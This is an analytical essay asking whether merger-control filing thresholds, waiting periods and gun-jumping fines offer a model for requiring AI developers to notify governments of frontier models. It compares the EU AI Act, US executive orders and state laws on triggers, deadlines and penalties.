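# Merger Filing Thresholds and Gun-Jumping Fines as a Model for AI Notification

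## Why merger law requires notice before a deal closes

Merger control is the law under which a public authority reviews mergers and acquisitions, usually before they close (that is, before ownership changes hands). Companies planning a large deal check it against a published filing threshold. If the deal exceeds the threshold, they must notify the authority and wait before closing. If they skip the notice or close too soon, they risk a fine even if the deal harms nobody. These duties come from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) in the United States and from *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), known as the EU Merger Regulation, in the European Union.

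Governments might be able to make AI developers give notice of their most powerful models in the same way, but this is an argument by analogy, not an established position in antitrust or AI policy. Whether the analogy holds depends first on what merger notice is for. American history is a good guide to that because the United States tried to police mergers without notice for about sixty years.

### Suing after the fact

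Section 7 of the Clayton Act outlawed anticompetitive mergers in 1914 but did not require anyone to announce one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, which both enforce US antitrust law, had to find out about deals for themselves. Some companies closed deals quickly and quietly to keep the agencies from finding out. According to the FTC's history of the Act, people called these "midnight deals".

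The El Paso Natural Gas case dominated the debate in Congress. In the mid-1950s El Paso was the only out-of-state supplier of natural gas to California. A rival, Pacific Northwest Pipeline, had no pipeline into the state, but its attempts to sell there had already won one large customer a price cut and other concessions. El Paso offered to swap shares in November 1956 and by May 1957 held 99.8 percent of Pacific Northwest's stock. The Justice Department sued that July. El Paso then asked the Federal Power Commission, the energy regulator at the time, for permission to absorb its rival's assets. It received permission on 23 December 1959 and merged the two companies eight days later, with the antitrust suit still open. These dates come from *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (1972), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, which later took over the case.

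The government lost at trial but won on appeal in April 1964, when the U.S. Supreme Court ordered divestiture (a forced sale of the acquired business) "without delay" in *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co* (1964). The Justice Department and El Paso then agreed on terms, but the Supreme Court rejected them because they would not restore a real competitor in California. A new judge heard from twenty-two intervening parties and nine would-be buyers, and the Supreme Court rejected his decree too, because of how it divided the gas reserves and the ties it left between El Paso and the new company. In December 1974, more than ten years after the original order, El Paso was still asking for changes to the terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *United States of America vs. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (1975).

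In 1972 the Colorado court found that competition among suppliers for California's new demand "no longer exists". The cause was a national gas shortage, not the merger. But the whole purpose of the remedy was to restore competition for new Californian customers, and by then neither El Paso nor any of the would-be buyers had gas to offer them.

El Paso was an extreme case, but ordinary cases also went badly. Baer (1996), then head of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, gave these figures in a speech for the Act's twentieth anniversary. The government won about 90% of its merger cases in that era. Yet Congress found that an average case brought after closing took five to six years, and the economist Kenneth Elzinga judged the relief unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases he studied. Three of the four cases he counted as successes involved mergers that never closed.

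Winning achieved so little because the buyer absorbs the acquired company during the litigation. It sells off or replaces the company's equipment, folds the technology and trademarks into its own, and moves or dismisses managers and staff. A court can still order a sale, but there may no longer be a working company to sell. Representative Peter Rodino, one of the three sponsors the Act is named after, told the House on 2 August 1976 that separating merged firms was "like trying to unscramble an omelet". Delay was also profitable for El Paso, which by Rodino's account in the Congressional Record (1976) made illegal profits of $24,000 a day and never gave them back.

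### Notice was not enough without a duty to wait

Baer also cites a count of 167 merger challenges between 1956 and 1971. The government asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that freezes a deal until trial, in only 50 of them. He infers that close to 70% of the problem mergers went undetected until it was too late to ask for one. That is probably too strong. In El Paso, the government knew about the deal but had no way to make the companies wait. It sued within months of the share purchase, more than two years before the companies merged their assets. The Supreme Court remarked that the companies had known of the antitrust charge almost from the start.

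The FTC's early experiments support the same conclusion. From 1967 it used its investigative powers to demand 60 days' notice of mergers in food distribution and cement, and in 1969 it extended the demand to large mergers generally. None of these programs required companies to delay closing. Even when the agency learned of a deal in good time, the deal could close before the staff had the evidence for an injunction, and companies that were free to close had no reason to answer the agency quickly. The FTC dropped the 60-day requirement in 1974. Designers of a notice rule for AI models should keep this history in mind, because it is much easier to legislate a duty to report than one to wait.

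A bill requiring advance notice failed in 1908, and another passed the House unanimously in 1957 but did not become law. The HSR Act, which President Ford signed on 30 September 1976, required both notice and a waiting period. Rodino's bill changed only the order of events, so that the government could examine a deal before it closed. He stressed that the test for an illegal merger stayed the same.

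Baer thought the notice requirement worked, though he was praising a programme he helped to run. His best evidence is a 1995 case that closely resembles El Paso. Questar, the only company carrying natural gas to Salt Lake City, wanted to buy half of Kern River, the one pipeline that might have competed with it. The FTC read the companies' documents before closing and decided to seek an injunction, and the companies gave up the deal within months. No court tested the FTC's view of the merger, so the case is evidence that the FTC could act quickly, but it does not show that the FTC was right.

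The burden was also larger than the sponsors had suggested. Rodino expected the bill to reach about 150 mergers a year. Companies filed 861 in fiscal 1979, the first full year of reporting, and 3,087 in fiscal 1996. Some of the gap arose because the final Act's thresholds differed from those in his bill. Critics complained at once. Latimer, in *Premerger Notification*, counted 100 pages of small-print rules and called them "runaway regulation". The complaints have continued, and in February 2026 a federal court struck down a longer filing form that the FTC had introduced a year earlier. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites an official estimate that the longer form cost filers an extra $139.3 million a year. The dispute is over how much companies should have to hand over. ITIF's *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger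 Notification* do not challenge the Act's purpose, and even use the old image of unscrambling eggs to describe it.

### The filing cycle and its clocks

The companies first check whether they have to file. In the United States, this depends on the value of the transaction, in many cases the size of the parties, and a list of exemptions. In the EU, it depends on turnover. If the deal is over the US threshold, the buyer and seller each file a form with the deal documents, financial statements and any competition analyses they prepared for the transaction. The Global Legal Post's *Law Over Borders Comparative Guide* (2026) estimates that this takes about ten business days after signing.

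The US waiting period then runs for 30 calendar days, or 15 if the deal is a cash tender offer (a public offer to buy shareholders' stock for cash) or arises from a bankruptcy. The two agencies decide which of them will review the deal. According to the FTC, the reviewing agency can end the wait early, let it run out, or issue a "second request", a demand for more documents and data. After a second request, the companies may not close until they have substantially complied with it and then waited another 30 days (10 for a cash tender offer or bankruptcy).

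The time the companies spend complying does not count towards either period. Complying typically takes months and millions of documents, according to The Global Legal Post, so the 30 days can turn into most of a year. Baer presents this as a deliberate incentive to answer quickly, since the second period starts only when the companies have answered and slow answers now delay their own deal. Companies that expect trouble sometimes withdraw and resubmit the filing before the first 30 days are up, which gives the agency more time and may spare them the second request.

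At the end of its review, the agency can drop the matter, settle for conditions that restore competition, or ask a federal court for an injunction. It cannot simply refuse permission, so the companies may close if no court stops the deal. But the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, which contains the text of the Act, expressly allows the agencies to sue later over a deal they let through, though such suits are very rare.

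In the EU, the European Commission itself decides whether a merger can go ahead, and the companies wait for its decision. The first phase lasts 25 working days, starting on the working day after a complete notification arrives. It extends to 35 if a member state asks to take over the case or the companies offer commitments, such as selling a business, as Better Regulation's *Article 10 Time limits for initiating proceedings and for decisions* (2004) sets out. More than 90% of cases end in this phase, according to the Commission's *Mergers procedures*. If serious concerns remain, the Commission opens an in-depth phase of 90 working days. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* lists extensions of 15 working days if the companies offer remedies in the later part of the phase, and up to 20 more at their request or with their agreement. The Commission then clears the merger, clears it with conditions,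 or prohibits it.

The longest route on paper totals 160 working days, or 32 weeks. Real reviews run longer, partly because the Commission can stop the clock when companies are late with information. A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane* reports that it did so in every in-depth review it opened or concluded in 2025. The Commission also moves much of the work into talks before the formal filing, since the first-phase deadline is the same for simple and hard cases. A regulator with a short statutory deadline will tend to find other ways to get more time, and there is no obvious reason why an AI regulator would behave differently.

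### Failing to file, closing early and filing falsely

Lawyers often use "gun-jumping" loosely for any procedural offence in merger control. It helps to keep three offences apart.

FindLaw's *Recent Penalties for HSR Non-Compliance* describes a case from the 1990s in which the FTC alleged that two companies, Mahle and Metal Leve, deliberately failed to file a deal that was over the threshold, after weighing the cost of compliance against the risk of a penalty. The settlement imposed the maximum legal penalty on both. Individuals can also be penalized. In 1997 the chairman of Figgie International agreed to pay $150,000 over an acquisition he had not reported.

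A company can also file properly but then close the deal, or start running the other business as its own, before the waiting period ends. This is gun-jumping in the strict sense, though the two firms can lawfully plan how to combine during the wait.

A company can also file on time and wait the required period, but give false or incomplete information. This offence does a different kind of damage, because the authority reviews the deal but with the wrong facts. US filers sign under penalty of perjury that the contents are true and correct.

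One deal can involve more than one of these violations, which is partly why people confuse them. A company that closes without ever filing has broken both the duty to notify and the duty to wait. Under the US statute, an incomplete form starts the waiting period only if the company attaches its reasons for the gaps. A company that leaves documents out without giving reasons and closes on day 31 may therefore have also closed too early.

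None of the three requires proof that the merger harmed competition. In the United States, anyone who "fails to comply with any provision" of the notice section is liable for a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, since raised for inflation. The test for competitive harm is in a separate section of the Clayton Act, so companies can be penalized over a harmless deal, and filing properly does not make an anticompetitive deal legal. EU law also allows fines for a missed notification, an early closing or a misleading answer, whatever the merger's effect on the market.

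An authority can punish a company for failing to give notice of a deal without showing that the deal caused harm. If it had to show harm first, it would need to bring the long trial after closing that the notice was meant to replace, and a company that hid its deal would be better off than one that reported it. The rule can still look harsh, because it punishes companies for missing paperwork even when the authority would have allowed the deal.

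### What AI developers would be notifying

It is fairly clear what merging companies must report and by when, but for AI the answer depends largely on what a few terms mean.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Training means running data through the model many times over and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

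training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. The developer can calculate this before training starts, much as merging companies know the price of their deal before they close it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Laws usually identify such models by training compute, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. As models improve, a fixed compute threshold that covers only the leading developers in one year may cover many developers behind the frontier a few years later.

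Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it is later released to the public. Staff may use the model to write software, for instance, or to help build its successor. People outside the company may not know that it exists. A duty to notify before public release would not cover this period.

The merger model is appealing partly because an AI authority should be able to handle the volume of filings. Training a frontier model takes so much money and hardware that only a few companies attempt it, and merger authorities already handle thousands of filings a year. A well-placed threshold would also exempt small developers.

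The events are also planned. A developer has to secure chips and electricity well before a large training run and chooses when to release the model, so it has time to file. But a merger has only one closing, while a model has a start of training, a first internal use and a public release. Lawmakers would have to decide which of these must wait.

AI can also cause harm that is hard to undo, the concern that finally moved Congress to act in 1976. If a developer publishes a model's parameters or a thief takes them, other people can copy them indefinitely, and no court order will bring the copies back. That is worse than El Paso, where a sale was at least possible. The problem is milder when a model runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off, though it can't reverse what people have already done with the model.

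## What AI developers must already tell governments

The European Union requires AI developers to notify it of their most powerful models and can fine those that don't. The US federal government required developers to report to it from October 2023 until January 2025, and now only invites them to share their models before release. California and New York have passed their own reporting laws.

These rules can be compared with merger control on five points: what triggers the duty to notify, who applies the test, when notice is due, whether the developer must then wait, and how large the penalty can be. The rules differ a good deal on the other four points, but none makes a developer hold a model back until an authority has examined it.

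### The EU threshold

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Every company that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content.

Developers of systemic-risk models have heavier duties. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act*, the developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

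Developers calculate their own model's compute and check it against the threshold, just as merging companies check their own deal against the filing threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example uses 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the EU threshold. Whether compute is a good trigger is disputed.

### Two weeks to notify

The European Commission's *Article 52*, part of an official online edition of the Act, gives the deadline. A developer must notify the Commission "without delay" and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission therefore receives both merger filings and AI notifications, though its AI Office handles the latter.

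The words about knowledge make the deadline much earlier. Suppose a developer commits on 1 March to training the 400-billion-parameter model, and knows then that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP. Training starts on 1 May and runs at a constant rate for 90 days, passing the threshold after 25 days, on 26 May. Notice is due by 15 March, two weeks after the developer knew, which is before training starts and four and a half months before it ends. If only the crossing counted, notice would be due on 9 June.

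The Act's drafters intended this. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the relevant part of the preamble, which explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing power in advance, so they can tell early that a model will cross the threshold. The recital adds that early notice matters most for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance is harder to secure after release. The reasoning behind the HSR Act is similar.

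However, Article 52 does not define when a developer "knows". A merger filing usually follows a signed, dated agreement, but training plans change when chips arrive late or early experiments give poor results. A developer that notified late could argue that its plan had not been firm. The Commission would then have to use internal records to reconstruct what the developer knew.

The notification itself can also be short. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which for the compute test could be little more than a calculation. US merger filers submit far more, because the agencies use the filing to judge the deal. An AI notification establishes which class the model belongs to, so the Commission has to get evidence about the model's risks in other ways.

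### Why the notice does not start a waiting period

Article 52 does not require the developer to stop training or postpone release after it notifies the Commission. The two weeks are a deadline for notifying, whereas the 30 days in the HSR Act are a waiting period during which the companies cannot close the deal. Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission to respond, and one would serve little purpose, since the developer can go ahead without a response.

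The Commission can also evaluate a model before release and restrict its access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). But it has to decide to use those powers, and the developer may carry on in the meantime. In merger control, the companies have to wait to merge even if the authority does nothing.

The EU system therefore resembles the FTC's old 60-day notice programme, which also required notice but imposed no waiting period. The AI Office has one advantage over the FTC, because a large training run takes months and a compliant developer will notify the office before most of that time has passed.

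The head start from notifying the Commission before training is less useful than it seems, because there is no model to test yet. When two companies file a merger, both businesses already exist, so the authority can study them at once. The Commission can use the months of training to ask about security and plan its evaluations, but it can examine the finished model only after training ends, and the Act reserves no time for that before release.

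### Disputing the classification

A developer over the threshold can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It must send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification. If the Commission finds them too weak, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision and does not suspend the developer's duties while it waits.

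The burden of proof is on the developer. This suits a rule based on a crude number, because a model might cross 10^25 FLOP and still perform poorly due to bad data, or do well only at a narrow range of tasks. The developer knows this best and has a strong incentive to say so. Merger control has no real equivalent. A company that thinks its large deal is harmless must still file and wait while the authority considers that argument.

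The Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative, even if the model is below 10^25 FLOP. It can do so when it learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody notified, or by applying the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters and the number of business users. An alert from the Act's scientific panel, a body of independent experts, can prompt a decision based on those criteria.

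A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation under Annex XIII, but only after six months and only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

Designation does little to punish a developer that hid its model, so any punishment has to come from the fine. Designation gives the model the status it would have had if the developer had notified on time, and by then the developer may have avoided months of scrutiny.

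### Fines of up to 3% of turnover

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, and one with €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

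The Commission can fine a developer for infringing the Act's relevant provisions, including the duty to notify. It can also fine a developer for ignoring a request for information, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation, or failing to carry out a measure it has requested. The maximum fine is the same for all of these. EU merger law, by contrast, sets a lower maximum for misleading information (1% of turnover) than for failing to notify or closing a deal early (10%).

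To fine a developer, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but, as in merger control, it does not have to show that anyone suffered harm. A developer that made a careful but wrong estimate of its compute might therefore escape a fine. EU merger fines have the same fault requirement, while the US merger penalty applies to anyone who "fails to comply".

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so a longer failure to notify should bring a larger fine. There is no daily rate like the one in the HSR Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond. The developer can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

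### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the duty to notify, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the power to fine developers began only on 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, but did not delay the fining power.

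On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such developers. He describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The requests showed that the Office now expected companies to have checked whether their models counted as general-purpose or systemic-risk. The Office also asked developers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties.

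The Office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. These could matter a good deal for the duty to notify, since the people most likely to know about a hidden training run work for the company running it.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. These questions all concerned models that the authorities already knew about.

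No fine or formal proceeding for failing to notify had become public by early December 2026. Every developer with a duty to notify may have done so. The Commission may also have missed some, or may still be reading the answers to its first requests. Four months without a public case is weak evidence either way, particularly since the Commission has to hear a developer before fining it.

In an open letter that Uuk also describes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to back full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on developers' self-declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. The signatories are campaigning for tougher enforcement, but they are right that the threshold relies on self-reporting. Outsiders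 cannot see how many operations a company used to train a model, whereas a large merger is hard to hide for long because ownership changes and customers notice.

### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

The United States had a compulsory federal reporting rule before the EU's came into effect. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, certain powerful models. The companies had to report their training activities, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

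Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The 400-billion-parameter model would have fallen below the general threshold, so its developer would have had to notify under the EU rule but not the American one.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) says developers had to share safety test results before public release. But the order did not make release depend on the government's reaction to those results, and it set no penalty of its own.

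President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, ending a duty that had lasted less than fifteen months. A notification system created by executive order has this practical weakness because the next president can revoke it alone, whereas repealing the HSR Act would take a vote of Congress.

### The draft that Trump did not sign

By spring 2026 the Trump administration wanted to see new models before release after all. The main reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed. The White House scheduled the signing of a new executive order for 21 May but called it off a few hours beforehand. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Binkley 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

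Press accounts of the unsigned draft differ on how long the government would have had with each model. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* gives 90 days, citing several sources on a version that circulated in the last day before the planned signing. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, report that one version allowed up to 90 days and that some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14. Broadband Breakfast cites a New York Times report that developers would hand over models between 14 and 90 days before release.

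These accounts are reasonably consistent. The draft went through several versions, the longest review period under discussion was 90 days, and some companies preferred about 14. "A 90-day review" fairly describes the late version that CyberScoop's sources had seen, but probably not every draft.

There is less doubt that the review was voluntary, since CyberScoop, Gold and Holmes, and Politico (as Broadband Breakfast relays it) all describe it that way. The sources who had seen or discussed the text did not describe a licensing rule. A casual reader could easily have taken the review for one, though, because CyberScoop opens by calling it a "testing and vetting regime" and Trump said he feared it could be a "blocker".

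### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. These might include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before its public release.

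The signed order cut the draft's 90-day review to 30 days, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, but the two periods end at different events. According to press accounts, the draft's 90 days ended at public release. The signed order's 30 days end at release to trusted partners, and public release may come later. The government could therefore have more than 30 days with a model before the public sees it.

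The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. This differs from a merger threshold because a developer cannot apply a secret test to its own model with any confidence, though it can calculate its training compute. Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered on that ground.

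Even for developers that take part, the order would allow access for at most 30 days and as little as one day, whereas the HSR Act normally requires a wait of at least 30 days.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot use the order as the legal basis for a compulsory review. Congress could still create one, and a later president could issue a different order.

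A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order, but the law firm Skadden says in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) that it may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner. That could put considerable pressure on a company that sells a lot to the government. But Skadden made these predictions before the programme was running, and nobody has yet documented a developer that suffered for refusing.

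### A framework that nobody has published

Morrison Foerster calculates in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) that the agencies had until 1 August 2026 to finish both the test and the framework. An official confirmed in early August that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

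CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether developers that joined could still share models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The June order does not require a licence, so the label would be accurate only if companies in practice felt unable to release a model without the government's agreement. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is so while the terms are secret.

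Secrecy is partly justified here, since a public list of the cyber tests would help people who want to build or misuse such a model. But merger control depends on a published threshold, which lets companies determine for themselves whether they must file and lets everyone else check whether the authority treats companies alike.

The administration has since tried other approaches. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a stalled draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, in which frontier developers would police themselves under common rules. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a White House accord on AI. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials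 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These milestones concern the companies' internal controls and do not require them to notify the government of a new model.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or inform an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. These larger developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to register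 with a new state office and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also taken up regulating frontier developers, in SB 315.

### The rules side by side

The EU AI Act comes closest to merger control. It has a published threshold that companies apply to themselves, a deadline for notice and a fine that does not depend on harm. It mainly lacks a waiting period. The state laws mostly require reports at release or after something goes wrong, by which time a merger authority would have finished its first review.

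| Rule | Trigger | Who applies the test | When notice is due | Must the company wait? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSR Act | Value of the deal and, in many cases, size of the parties | The companies | Before closing | Yes, usually 30 days, and longer after a second request | $10,000 a day in the statute, since raised for inflation |
| EU Merger Regulation | Turnover | The companies | Before closing | Yes, until clearance | 10% of worldwide turnover |
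| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The developer, though the Commission can designate a model | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing that the model will meet it | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US order of 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | The developer | Ongoing reports during development | No | None in the order |
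| US order of June 2026 | Classified test of cyber capabilities | The NSA director | No duty; voluntary access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; some duties only above $500 million in revenue | The developer | Public report at release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No | $1 million per violation |
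| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue | The developer | Registration; incidents within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

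## Filing thresholds and who applies them

A filing threshold determines who must report a deal, not whether the deal is harmful. Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies to mergers of any size, so two small firms that dominate a local market can violate it with a deal far below the threshold. A very large deal between companies in unrelated industries may require a filing but raise no concern. The threshold uses facts that companies can look up to select the deals most likely to be worth an authority's time.

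This works only if companies know those facts before they act and outsiders can check them. The measure should also be at least somewhat related to harm, or the authority will spend its time on the wrong cases. Merger thresholds meet the first two conditions well but are only a tolerable guide to harm. Training compute does worse on all three, and it too is weakest as a guide to harm.

### The American test

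The HSR Act test starts with the value of what the buyer will hold after the deal. The law firm Baker McKenzie sets out the figures for 2026. A deal may need a filing if that value exceeds $133.9 million. If the value is $535.5 million or less, a filing is required only if one side has annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the companies must file whatever their size. Deals of any value can be exempt, such as purchases of goods in the ordinary course of business.

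Suppose a company with $300 million in annual sales pays $140 million for a manufacturer with $30 million in sales. The price is above $133.9 million and both companies are large enough, so they must file unless an exemption applies.

Now suppose the manufacturer has only $20 million in sales and $20 million in assets. The price is the same, but both figures are below $26.8 million, so nobody has to file.

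If the buyer pays $540 million, the companies must file even if the target has no sales, unless an exemption applies.

The "company" here is the whole corporate group. As Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees* explains, each side must count its ultimate parent and every entity that parent controls. If the manufacturer with $20 million in sales belongs to a group with $400 million, the second deal needs a filing after all.

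The Act is also more lenient when the target is not a manufacturer. In a deal like the first one, only the target's assets would count toward the $26.8 million threshold. A software company with $30 million in sales and $15 million in assets would therefore not meet the test, but a manufacturer with the same figures would.

### The European test

The EU Merger Regulation bases its filing thresholds on turnover rather than the price of the deal. Under its main test, the companies must notify the Commission if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in turnover within the EU. They are exempt if each company earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state, because such a deal mostly affects one country and is left to that country's merger law. A second test, with lower figures, covers some deals that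 don't meet the first but involve substantial sales in at least three member states.

A buyer with a worldwide turnover of €6 billion, including €2 billion in the EU, and a target with €400 million, including €300 million in the EU, must notify the Commission of their deal. But if the buyer earns €1.5 billion of its EU turnover in Germany and the target earns €240 million there, each earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same country, so the exception applies. If the target earned that €240 million in France instead, they would have to notify the Commission, because their main markets would be in different countries.

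### Why companies can apply the test themselves

Merging companies rarely have to guess at these numbers. The buyer and seller, who have opposite interests, negotiate the price and write it into a contract before closing. Their turnover is in their audited accounts, which they prepare for shareholders, lenders and tax authorities whether or not they merge. A company that understated its sales to avoid filing would have to mislead them too.

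It is sometimes hard to tell whether a deal meets the threshold. If part of the price depends on how the business performs after the sale, the buyer has to estimate that part. Lawyers also argue about which entities a parent controls. But most deals are well above or below the threshold, and an authority that suspects a company missed a filing can read the contract and the accounts.

Such clear numbers describe a company's past, so they can miss its future importance to competition. Pacific Northwest, the potential rival that El Paso bought, would have scored zero on a test based on Californian gas sales. The manufacturer with $20 million in sales might be the only firm about to launch a rival to the buyer's main product, and the buyer could still purchase it for $140 million without telling anyone.

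A crude numerical threshold is better than a rule requiring companies to report any deal that matters to competition. Under such a rule, companies would have to judge for themselves whether a deal matters, which is the authority's job, and they would have every reason to decide that it doesn't. Governments can fill some of the gaps a threshold leaves with powers to review smaller deals, but those powers have caused legal trouble of their own, as the Illumina case shows.

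### Estimating compute before training

In an AI threshold, training compute takes the place of deal value. The formula from the first section (six operations per parameter per token) gives the following for two models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- 120 billion parameters: 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^25 operations

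The first model is below the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and the second is just above it. With this much training text, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should make this estimate before they start pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from most of its data. The guidelines are not binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer over the threshold reports its estimate to two significant figures and explains its method. A developer below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute, because later training might put the model over the threshold.

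Developers therefore know their compute in advance, though less exactly than merging companies know a price. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. With that margin, an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on the wrong side of the threshold. The 120-billion-parameter model falls well inside that range, while the 70-billion-parameter model is safely below it. If merging companies had the same margin around their $133.9 million threshold, they could not be sure whether to file for deals priced between $103 million and $191 million.

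The definition of training compute can matter even more than the margin of error. As a general rule, developers must count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines then draw some finer lines:

| Counts towards the threshold | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-team tests |
| Generating training data that stays private, including samples the developer discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
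| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a larger model whose outputs the new one learns from |
| | Failed experiments that only teach the staff something |

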